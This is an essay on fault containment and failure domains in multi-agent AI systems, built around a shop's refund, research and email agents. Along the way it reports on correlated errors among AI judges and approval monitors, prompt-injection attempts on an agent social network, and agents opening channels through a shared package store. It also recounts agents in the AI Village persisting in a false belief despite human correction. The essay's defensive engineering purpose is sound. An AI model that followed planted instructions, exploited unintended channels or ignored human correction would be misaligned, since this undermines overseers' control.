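The shop might try to fix the 90-day problem by adding "Do not rely on notes about return periods" to the refund agent's prompt. The arrow from shared memory would remain, because the harness would still give the model the notes. Jarmak makes the same point about permissions, since a warning doesn't change what the agent's passwords let it access.

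In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) show how much wording can matter and where its influence ends. They gave groups of four agents short arithmetic tasks and a scratch store that the prompt described to each agent as its own. Two agents in each group each had half of one calculation. For example, one could work out that the digits of 659838 add up to 39, but needed a second sum from a number that only its partner had. No prompt mentioned other agents or said that they all shared the store.

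When the prompt included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running gpt-6-astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in one run of 50. For gpt-5.4-mini, removing the sentence reduced the number of runs in which this happened from 33 to 11. When each agent had a private store, this never happened with any model tested, because agents had no access to one another's entries.

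So wording can change how often faults spread along an arrow, sometimes drastically. The fault hypothesis should include this as a lower rate, but the map should stay the same because the effect varies between models and is easy to undo. Someone editing the prompt could add that harmless-looking sentence and raise the figure from one run back to 50. Outright bans can fail too, as the ban on cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

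The shop has to change something outside the model to remove an arrow. Jarmak did this in a benchmark by replacing an instruction, which told the model not to modify certain files, with file ownership rules that made the operating system refuse the writes. The shop could similarly use a harness that never passes policy notes to the refund agent.

### Unknown links

The method covers only the links that somebody thinks to draw, and some links run outside the system. Suppose the email agent promises a customer 90 days, and the customer quotes the promise in their next message. The research agent reads that message and writes a new note. The error returns to shared memory through a customer who isn't in the table, possibly after staff deleted the original.

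*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes longer routes by which faults can spread between agents that have no direct relationship. One organisation's agent may publish a faulty tool in a public registry, where another organisation's agent finds and uses it. Agents may also respond to the same market signal, and each agent's action then becomes part of the signal that the others read. A company can vet its own agents thoroughly and still be exposed through infrastructure it doesn't own. The shop can ask its suppliers what they depend on, but it can't check every answer, so it should mark outside services on its map as points beyond which the dependencies aren't fully known.

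Automated tools also miss links inside the system. Wang and colleagues used their program to look for routes by which text in a prompt could influence a sensitive action, such as sending data or running a command. They then inspected 100 unflagged agents that had powerful tools and found nine with a risky route. The causes of these misses included custom code and tools that the system attached while running. Of 100 warnings they sampled, 27 were false alarms, but in 25 of those the route was real and the program had only overrated the danger of the action at its end. The shop still has to check its account settings too, because source code can't show everything a password gives access to.

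### Links that agents create while running

Some links between parts of a system go unused until an agent finds them. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents it meant to keep isolated during tests had access to the same store of software packages, which became a channel between them. A map of that system based on each part's intended purpose would have shown the store only as a source of software.

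Abrahamsson and colleagues found that this can happen without any intention to communicate. Their agents wrote to the store about equally often whether it was shared or private, which suggests they were keeping notes for themselves. But in 493 of the 501 runs where a list of entries included one from another agent, some agent then read an entry that another had written. Agents could also interfere with each other by accident. In one run, two agents working on unrelated problems saved their answers under the same name, and the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The first agent later read 77, judged it incorrect and submitted 52.

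A test that finds no such link doesn't show that none exists. In 100 runs with gemini-3.7-flash, no agent that needed its partner's result wrote its own half to the store, so there was nothing useful to find there. A developer who tested with that model and later switched to gpt-6-astra would have opened a channel without changing the store. It is safer to draw arrows in both directions between any two parts that can write to and read from the same place, even if nobody has seen them do it.

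### Maps that go out of date

Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that a periodically updated inventory can't keep up with agents, because agents' connections change while they run and people review them only occasionally. They propose scanning the agents' configuration files after every change and on a schedule, and checking whether the supplier has released a new version of the model. This keeps the map current with the files, but the scan relies on each agent's declared dependencies, so it will miss any link that nobody declared. AWS advertises tools that discover dependencies in hours, but that claim is about infrastructure, which mainly belongs to the needs graph.

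The shop can repeat the four steps whenever it adds a tool, changes a password or switches supplier. Between those changes, it can compare the map with its log. If each entry in shared memory is labelled with the agent that wrote it, a simple program can list every time one agent read another's work. If the log shows a read or write that has no matching arrow on the map, the map is incomplete.

The comparison doesn't work in reverse. The scheduler might run for years using its administrator's password only for reminders. The log would look normal, but a single bad job could still let a fault in the email agent reach the order database.

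## Faults that strike every domain at once

Tracing the arrows in a system diagram shows which parts can pass a fault to one another, but it can miss a common cause, because people rarely draw a design that parts share, a supplier's supplier or the route by which updates arrive.

Parts built to the same design share its mistakes. Retraining a model on a narrow task can change the behavior of every agent that runs on it. Services from different companies may indirectly depend on the same supplier. A configuration channel, which carries new settings to running machines, can deliver a bad setting to all of them within seconds.

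Reliability engineers distinguish the root cause of such a failure from its coupling factor, as Rausand does in the university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*. If a cooling fault overheats two servers, the cooling fault is the root cause and the room they share is the coupling factor. Designers often choose the coupling factors, even though they can't prevent every root cause.

### The beta-factor model

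Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. Its simplest model of common causes uses one number, β (beta), which is the share of each part's failures that hit all the redundant parts together. The remaining failures, a share of 1 − β, occur independently. If each of two parts fails with a small probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

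βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose the shop has two checks on its agents' answers, and each check misses 1% of bad ones. If the checks are independent, both miss 0.01% of bad answers. With β = 0.1, a tenth of each check's misses are common to both, which is 0.1% of bad answers. The other 0.9% are independent, so both checks miss another 0.9% squared, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, about eleven times as many as independent checks would miss, and the common misses make up more than 90% of it.

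Under the shop's fault hypothesis, there are 100 wrong answers a day. If the two checks failed independently, a wrong answer would get past both about once every 100 days. With β = 0.1, this would happen about once every nine days. Adding more checks can't reduce the probability of a wrong answer passing them all below βp, and this floor also limits the gain from adding more domains.

exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the ranges listed in the functional safety standard IEC 61508. They are 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for equipment in the field, such as sensors and valves. A β of 0.1 is therefore at the pessimistic end for machinery. For two checks that both use language models, it is probably optimistic.

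### Two units with the same software

When redundant units share a design error, β can be close to 1. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes them as identical in hardware and software.

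Each unit ran a routine that converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, and had left this conversion unprotected because they thought the value would stay well below the limit. On Ariane 5 the value was too large and the conversion failed. The routine was still running after lift-off, although its results were useful only before then.

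The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed within one 72-millisecond data cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and broke apart.

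Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the spare is probably healthy. The Inquiry Board concluded that the Ariane programme had prepared only for random faults. The shutdown rule switched off two units with working hardware, when they could have kept sending their best estimates. The shop would make a similar mistake if its harness responded to a misread policy by sending the same text to a second copy of the same model.

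### Programs written separately

Engineers can try to avoid shared design errors by asking separate teams to write the same program, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. This is called N-version programming. If the versions fail independently, the majority answer should rarely be wrong.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

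Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers came from two universities, but all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

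The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson said N-version programming might still be useful. They rejected only the assumption that the versions fail independently and the very high reliability that designers had calculated from it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs had the same geometrical error, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

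Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, across all 17,296 possible groups. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all failures, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, nearly as many as the typical flawed program, because voting removed the unusual mistakes but left the common ones.

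Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, that share dropped below 30%. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt, so giving one model two wordings of the prompt is a poor substitute for adding a second model.

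### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Anyone who uses one model to check another needs to know how often both accept the same false answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

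Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make unusually similar errors.

More recent studies measure what this does to checking. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

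n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points because less accurate judges outvoted it.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed. But adjusting for that disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between this panel and one whose judges err independently on the main dataset. The panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on a separate task, in which the judges chose the better of two answers.

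Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. This is a small sample, and a few errors in the answer key would inflate the rate. But if the rate is roughly right, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above about 95%.

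#### What a second model family is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models from five families. They asked how often two models would both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), both accept

p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is small, ρ is nearly equivalent to β. Language models can therefore be compared with the machinery in the safety standard, but only roughly, because these models' error rates were well above 1%.

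Gorbett and colleagues measured the models' judgements partly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the particular models mattered much more than whether they belonged to the same family.

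A second family would help the shop somewhat more, because its checks are more accurate. At high error rates, two models often make the same mistake by chance, and diversity does nothing about that. At a 1% miss rate, nearly all joint misses come from correlation:

| The shop's two checks | Bad answers that both miss |
|---|---|
| 1% misses each, independent | 0.01% |
| 1% misses each, correlation 0.26 | 0.27% |
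| 1% misses each, correlation 0.36 | 0.37% |
| 0.5% misses each, correlation 0.36 | 0.18% |
| 1% and 5% misses, correlation 0.26 | 0.61% |

Changing model families cuts the joint misses by about a quarter, while halving each check's own miss rate cuts them by half. In the last row, the shop replaces one check with a model that differs more but is less accurate, and the pair does worse than the two similar models.

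The same concern applies to any system in which several models must approve an action. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that the approval rule should depend on which models can be fooled together.

### How one file stopped Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. Its machines are in data centres in hundreds of cities, so a power cut in one city affects few others. But on 18 November 2025, a single file caused much of the network to fail.

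The file belonged to Bot Management, a product that uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a program. The file listed the features, or individual traits, that the model uses. A database query rebuilt it every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to the whole network at once because bot operators change tactics quickly.

Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that its engineers had changed permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The change was meant to improve security, and it let users see some underlying tables that they could already access. The query used to build a file of features did not specify a database, so it began returning duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. From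 11:20, visitors to many customers' websites saw error pages.

Two symptoms led Cloudflare's team to suspect an attack. The network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out, because engineers were updating the database cluster in stages and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Cloudflare's status page, which ran entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence. Engineers stopped sending out new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

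Cloudflare happened to be running two versions of its core proxy, the software that handles each request. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away real people. Having two designs didn't prevent the failure, and the old version's failure was harder to notice.

The outage also took down Turnstile, Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots. The company's login page used Turnstile, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the settings they might have used to route around the problem.

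ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage November 18 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services. A company using one for its main model and the other for its backup could have had trouble with both.

On 5 December 2025, another configuration change broke 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had been trying to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, Cloudflare explained that the outages had each followed a configuration change sent across its network within seconds, whereas it released new software gradually, starting with its own employees.

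### Cloudflare's remedy

Cloudflare finished the resulting programme, which it called "Fail Small", in spring 2026. It made three main changes.

Cloudflare now releases configuration changes in stages. A new system called Snapstone packages a change and releases it to a small part of the network, then to progressively larger parts. It monitors the health of each stage and automatically reverses the change if something looks wrong. For some services, Cloudflare also runs separate copies for different groups of customers and updates the copy for non-paying customers first.

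The software also now keeps using the last good file if it can't read a new one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no good file, the software either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it, depending on what the responsible team chose in advance. For Bot Management, the software lets traffic through.

Finally, engineers have emergency access that doesn't depend on the network they are trying to repair. During the outages, Cloudflare's own security products had blocked some of them from tools they needed. The company built backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026.

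Cloudflare expects that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system withdrew it. This is plausible, because that file caused crashes within minutes. A file that produced wrong bot scores without causing a crash, as happened on the old proxy, would be harder to catch. Health checks would have to cover the scores as well as the error rate. Failing stale would not help, since the software would read the file without error.

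A model that confuses days and months would pass any check on response times and error codes, so somebody has to check whether its answers are right. The shop can do this when it edits the instructions that all three agents share. Suppose a new version raises the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 5%. If the shop sends it to every agent and takes a day to notice, customers get about 400 extra wrong answers. If the shop first tries the new version on 100 conversations and staff read them all, they can expect to find about five wrong answers instead of one. That is enough to raise suspicion, though by chance they might find only two. The same procedure works for a new model if the supplier lets the shop choose which version it uses.

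### What it costs to lower beta

Each way of lowering β removes one coupling factor and leaves others in place.

| Change | What it costs | What the domains still share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a second model from another company | Two sets of fees, prompts and tests | Much of the same training text, and the same written policy |
| Use an ordinary program as the second check | Time to write it, and it covers only rules that someone can state exactly | The same written policy |
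| Release changes in stages | Slower repairs, and two versions to support at once | Faults that were already there |
| Buy network, hosting and login services from separate suppliers | Duplicate fees, and practice in switching between them | Suppliers further down that neither contract mentions |

Cost used to be the main objection to writing a program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions at around N times the cost of one, and notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. Deciding what the programs should do is no easier, though. Some of the shared faults that Ron and colleagues found came from an ambiguous passage in the specification. If the shop's returns policy doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, adding a second model won't resolve the ambiguity.

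Staged release slows changes down, which is a problem when the change is itself a repair. Cloudflare was hurrying to block attackers before both of its outages. It decided that near-instant release is "rarely necessary", but a company under attack may consider it necessary. A practical compromise is to keep an instant route for restoring an earlier version or switching something off, since people have already seen the system work in those states. Staged release also doesn't protect against dormant faults. Both of Ariane's units had carried the same error since before launch, and the same flight data triggered it in each.

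An ordinary program is probably the shop's best second check on return dates, because a few lines of code can compare the order date with today's date and won't misread a holiday promotion. The shop would still need a second model or a person to judge whether an email is misleading, since a program can't do that.

Like any redundancy, diversity adds new faults. A second model needs its own prompt, connection to the harness and updates, and any of these can go wrong. The system also needs a component to combine the two checks' verdicts, and a bug in that component affects every answer.

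Adding a second check can also increase false alarms. Suppose each of the shop's checks wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, and the shop holds back any answer that either check rejects. One check stops about 99 good answers a day, and two independent checks stop about 197. Two checks that make the same mistakes stop fewer than that, because they often reject the same answers. Making the checks more independent therefore catches more bad answers but also gives staff more good ones to review by hand.

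These costs are easier to justify when the shop can measure the benefit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. The shop's target is much lower, so it could test both checks on 10,000 answers that it knows are wrong. If each check misses 1% of them, both would miss about one answer if the checks are independent, and about 11 if β = 0.1.

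## Criteria for placing the boundaries

The shop can map how faults spread and estimate how often its checks will fail together, but it still has to choose which parts belong in one failure domain. It could put all three agents behind one boundary, give each agent its own, or separate only the refund agent. Aircraft and car designers face the same choice when they run several functions on one computer, and their rules are a good starting point.

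### Partitions on an aircraft

Aircraft traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. Faults rarely spread between functions because the functions shared little. But this equipment was expensive and heavy. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, put the number of processors in a large airliner's main functions at up to 50, and a single faulty one could prevent take-off.

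Running several functions on shared computers saves equipment but gives faults new routes. Rushby attributes the loss of the spacecraft Phobos 1 to one of these, in which a keyboard buffer overflowed into memory belonging to a flight control function. Partitioning is meant to close such routes. Rushby's standard is that a partitioned system should contain faults as well as an ideal system in which each function has its own processor and a dedicated line carries every message between functions. This takes two kinds of partitioning:

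- Partitioning in space stops software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or commanding its devices. Hardware typically checks every memory access against a table of permitted addresses.
- Partitioning in time stops software in one partition from affecting the service that another gets from shared resources, including its speed and regularity. For example, a small control program might give a partition 20 milliseconds out of every 100, and a timer takes the processor back if the partition overruns.

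Taking the processor back from an overrunning partition may not be enough, because the partition could be holding a device that others need. Rushby recommends giving each shared device a manager that checks and limits every partition's requests. On the Clementine spacecraft, a software fault sent garbage along a data line that had no such check, and a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

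ARINC 653, an aviation industry standard, defines the interface between programs in partitions and the operating system. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for this kind of software, points out that the standard explicitly doesn't guarantee robust partitioning. A designer who buys a compliant operating system still has to show that it keeps the partitions isolated from one another.

### Mixed criticality in cars

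ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, gives safety-related parts a level from A to D, with D the strictest. It calls successful separation between parts "freedom from interference", meaning that no failure can spread from one part to another in a way that could violate a safety requirement.

Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, doubted that this definition captured what its writers meant. The standard defines a cascade as one part's failure causing another's, and a failure as the loss of a part's ability to do its job. A part that floods its neighbour with messages while still doing its own job hasn't failed in this sense. Drew (2017) replied that anyone who used this as a reason not to fix the part would have bigger problems than the standard's wording. The distinction matters more for AI, because the research agent may answer its own customer well while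 leaving a note that misleads the refund agent. The shop should therefore count any harmful effect on another part as interference, even if the part causing it seems to be working.

The main danger is that a fault in a less critical part will disable a more critical one. exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms* quotes a passage of the standard that describes interference in this direction. If designers can't rule out such interference, they have to build every part in the domain to the highest safety level that any one part needs.

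Developing every component to the highest safety level can be very expensive. TASKING's *Freedom from Interference Pt 1* (2021) describes a car's control unit with 150 software components and over 1,000 connections between them. Only 14 of the components are relevant to safety, but without adequate separation the other 136 would have to meet the same safety level. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, calls developing everything to the highest level "Maximum ASIL Design" and separating components with different levels "Mixed ASIL Design". ASIL is the term for a safety level in the ISO 26262 standard.

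Rushby gives the same rule for aircraft and notes that its cost discourages designers from adding useful extras, such as continuous self-tests. The mechanism that separates the parts must also meet the highest level, since the most critical part relies on it. Rushby recommends separating even equally critical functions from each other, because showing that software does nothing unintended is harder than showing that it does its job.

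### What carries over to AI

Partitioning memory and processor time works well for agents too. The shop's harness can run each agent as a separate program, stop agents from writing to one another's histories, and give each a quota of requests to the hosted model. The shop should also limit the amount of text each agent sends, because an agent can make few requests but send an enormous amount of text with each one. Rushby notes that a faulty partition can similarly stay within its time limit but use the time in many short bursts, so that the extra switching slows the other partitions down.

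The rule about building everything to the highest level is harder to apply to a rented model, because the shop can't rebuild it the way a car maker can pay to develop a minor component to level D. The shop can test the model and restrict what it does, but if a function needs to be more reliable than the model, the only option is to separate that function from the model's mistakes.

The hardest effects to contain within a partition are those that come from the meaning of a message. Rushby offers a simpler version of the standard, in which software in one partition behaves the same whatever the software in other partitions does. Engineers could then test each function with the other partitions empty. But Rushby acknowledges that this version needs an exception for functions that exchange data, because a message is supposed to affect its receiver.

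On an aircraft, the exception can be narrow. An altitude reading is a number within a known range, so the autopilot can reject an impossible one. For a language model, the exception covers nearly everything, because a sentence can influence anything the model does next. The refund agent might read "this customer has waited long enough" as a fact, a complaint or an instruction to pay. Even a system that met Rushby's standard perfectly, with separate processors and dedicated lines, would still deliver the 90-day note.

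A fixed form with a few fields limits what a message can contain more than free text does, but the receiving agent still has to interpret the fields. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Australian government commissioned, warns that agents from different organisations may understand a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently. The shop can therefore only reduce the influence of other agents' messages on the refund agent, whereas it can guarantee that agent's share of processor time.

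### Eight criteria

Each criterion below comes with a question about two parts of a system. A "yes" is a reason to put a boundary between those parts, though the answer to any of the questions can be misleading.

#### Severity of harm

A part that can do serious harm needs strict testing, and so does everything that shares its domain. This is a reason to put a boundary between two parts when only one of them could cause a loss that the shop would refuse to accept, such as $1,000 in a day.

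The shop should judge the severity of a fault in any part by everything that part can reach on the map. The research agent seems harmless next to the refund agent because it only looks things up, but its reach includes the refunds that followed from the 90-day note.

#### Whether effects can be undone

Resetting a domain repairs only what is inside it. One criterion for placing a boundary between two parts is therefore whether only one of them can cause an effect that the shop cannot reverse by itself.

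Payments are usually hard to reverse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that once an agent has committed its organisation to another organisation, undoing the commitment requires the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute or legal action, all of which move at human speed or slower. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend classifying an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The system then blocks the dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. Asking people about every action would lead them to approve requests by reflex.

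This criterion can make reading data look safer than it is. Looking up an address leaves nothing to restore, but the shop can't take the address back once an agent has emailed it to the wrong customer.

#### Authority held

A faulty part of a domain may be able to use every permission in that domain, so one reason to place a boundary between two parts is that one holds a permission the other never needs. For example, the refund agent has the payment service password, which the research agent doesn't need.

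Separate passwords achieve little if the refund agent pays whatever the research agent requests. The refund agent is then what engineers call a confused deputy, a component that misuses its authority on another's behalf. Language models are especially prone to this because they tend to treat a request from another agent as already approved.

A list of permissions can also be out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Its manager lowers the limit to $10,000 during a long negotiation, but the agent checks it only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

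#### Trust in the data read

A model may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, researchers found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If outsiders can choose the text that one part of a system reads but not the text that another part reads, a boundary between the two can keep the first part from getting valuable permissions.

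A source may become unsafe after the shop has checked it. Moltbook had a flaw that let anyone edit existing posts, so a post could change after somebody had vetted it. Internal sources can also contain outsiders' words. If customers can type delivery instructions into the shop's order database, the agents will read those too.

#### Shared state

If two parts must constantly change the same records, a boundary between them will not stop a fault in one from affecting the other. A boundary can work if each part can do its job with its own copy of the data or with read-only access. The refund agent needs to read orders but never has to edit them, so read-only access is enough.

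Parts of a system that keep separate data may still affect the same thing outside it. For example, if one agent can issue refunds, another can issue vouchers, and neither sees the other's records, they might compensate a customer twice for the same late parcel.

#### Rate of change

Any change can introduce a fault, so a change to one part of a domain is a reason to retest the rest. If one part changes more often than the shop can retest the other, the two may belong in separate domains. For example, the shop might edit the email agent's prompt every week but change its refund rules only twice a year.

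A part can also become wrong without changing. A note about a holiday promotion might be true in December but false in January. Rushby describes Kopetz's proposal that aircraft sensors send each reading with an expiry time, until which the reading will be accurate enough. If the oil temperature changes by at most 1% of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, the reading will be accurate enough for half a second. The shop could put an expiry date on every note about its policies.

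#### How soon someone would notice an error

One criterion for placing a boundary between two parts is whether one part's errors would reach the other before anyone noticed. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more parts can use it. The shop allows an hour to catch a wrong note, but the refund agent could act on it within seconds. A boundary lets the shop hold the note until a program has checked it.

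Noticing an error doesn't always stop it. This happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

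#### Who has the power to stop it

One criterion for placing a boundary between two parts is whether the shop could stop one alone but would need another organisation's help to stop the other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can stop them all. In the second, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, so each can stop its own agents and the platform may be able to suspend the rest. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no one has authority over all of them.

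No single operator can halt a fault spreading across the open internet. Operators would have to act together, but they have no forum for this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after interrupting everyone's service. Such a failure domain has no owner who can decide to shut it down. The shop should therefore place a boundary at the limit of what it can shut down itself, even if every other criterion favours keeping the parts together.

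The shop may reach that point sooner than it expects, because a growing share of people who ask companies for refunds use their own AI agents to do it. If a customer's agent and the shop's email agent get stuck answering each other, the shop can stop only its own agent.

A stop button can also give false confidence, because an agent may have started other agents that keep running after it stops, or sent payments that are already on their way. Whoever is responsible for stopping a domain needs controls in the protected core (the set of parts that must survive every planned fault) that can stop everything the domain started.

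### The case against dividing

The separate autopilot and autothrottle had excellent fault containment, but no higher-level function coordinated them. This caused problems because raising an aircraft's nose affects its speed, and changing the thrust affects its path. Rushby quotes an engineer, Lambregts, who reported that each system constantly upset the other's control, especially in turbulence. On newer aircraft, manufacturers reduced this to an acceptable level in cruise, but only after difficult and costly development.

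Rushby blames the problem on a division of functions that was largely a historical accident. That division also led to complicated combinations of modes that can confuse pilots, and such confusion has contributed to fatal crashes. So a boundary can contain faults well and still make the whole system less safe.

Splitting one agent into several can cause similar trouble because each one sees less of the conversation. For example, a customer might mention that the shop has already sent a replacement coat, but the form passed to the refund agent has no field for replacements. The refund agent then issues a refund for a coat that the shop has already replaced.

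Handoffs also add errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The paper also gives an invented example in which a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in plain text without a departure city, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with an empty "departure airport" field would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

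Boundaries also add delay. When partitions on an aircraft take turns on a fixed schedule, a function that needs an answer from a function in another partition must wait at least until its own next turn. That wait might last a tenth of a second, while an extra handoff between language models may take several seconds.

Some companies avoid most handoff errors by letting only one agent work at a time and passing it the customer's whole original request, but this also passes on every misleading sentence in it. Huang and Zhou describe the general trade-off that tighter containment limits both the damage an agent can do and the work it can do. They recommend the tightest limits that still let the agent accomplish its task.

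### Where to put the refund agent

The shop is considering two plans. In the shared plan, all three agents stay in one domain with their common memory, and the refund agent reads the whole conversation. In the separate plan, the refund agent has its own domain and no access to shared memory. The research agent sends it a form with an order number, an item and a reason from a fixed list. The refund agent looks up the order itself, without the customer's delivery instructions. An ordinary program checks the 30-day limit.

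| Criterion | Shared plan | Separate plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | All three agents need the strictest testing | The refund agent needs the strictest testing, and the others need it only for what they put on the form | Separate |
| Whether effects can be undone | A wrong note can turn into a payment within seconds | A wrong note can't reach the refund agent directly | Separate |
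| Authority held | A fault in any agent may reach the payment password | Other agents can only submit a form | Separate |
| Trust in the data read | The agent that pays also reads customers' messages | It reads only the form and selected order data | Separate |
| Shared state | The refund agent sees the whole conversation | It misses anything that the form leaves out | Shared |
| Rate of change | Editing the email prompt means retesting refunds | Refunds need retesting only when the form, the model or the refund rules change | Separate |
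| How soon someone would notice | Refunds may go out before anyone checks the note | A program checks every request before payment | Separate |
| Who has the power to stop it | The shop can stop the agents but not payments already sent | The same | Neither |

The conflict is between shared state, which favours giving the refund agent the whole conversation, and the criteria that favour keeping it away from text written by other people. A rough estimate of what each plan would cost is more useful for deciding than a count of the rows, since several rows describe the same risk.

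Suppose the shop gets 500 refund requests a day, averaging $60 each, and one wrong note a day affects refunds. If the note stays in place for an hour, about 21 requests arrive in that time. With an adoption rate between 0.2 and 0.9, the shared plan leads to 4 to 19 wrong refunds a day, or about $250 to $1,125. This assumes the note matters to all 21 requests, so the true figure is probably lower.

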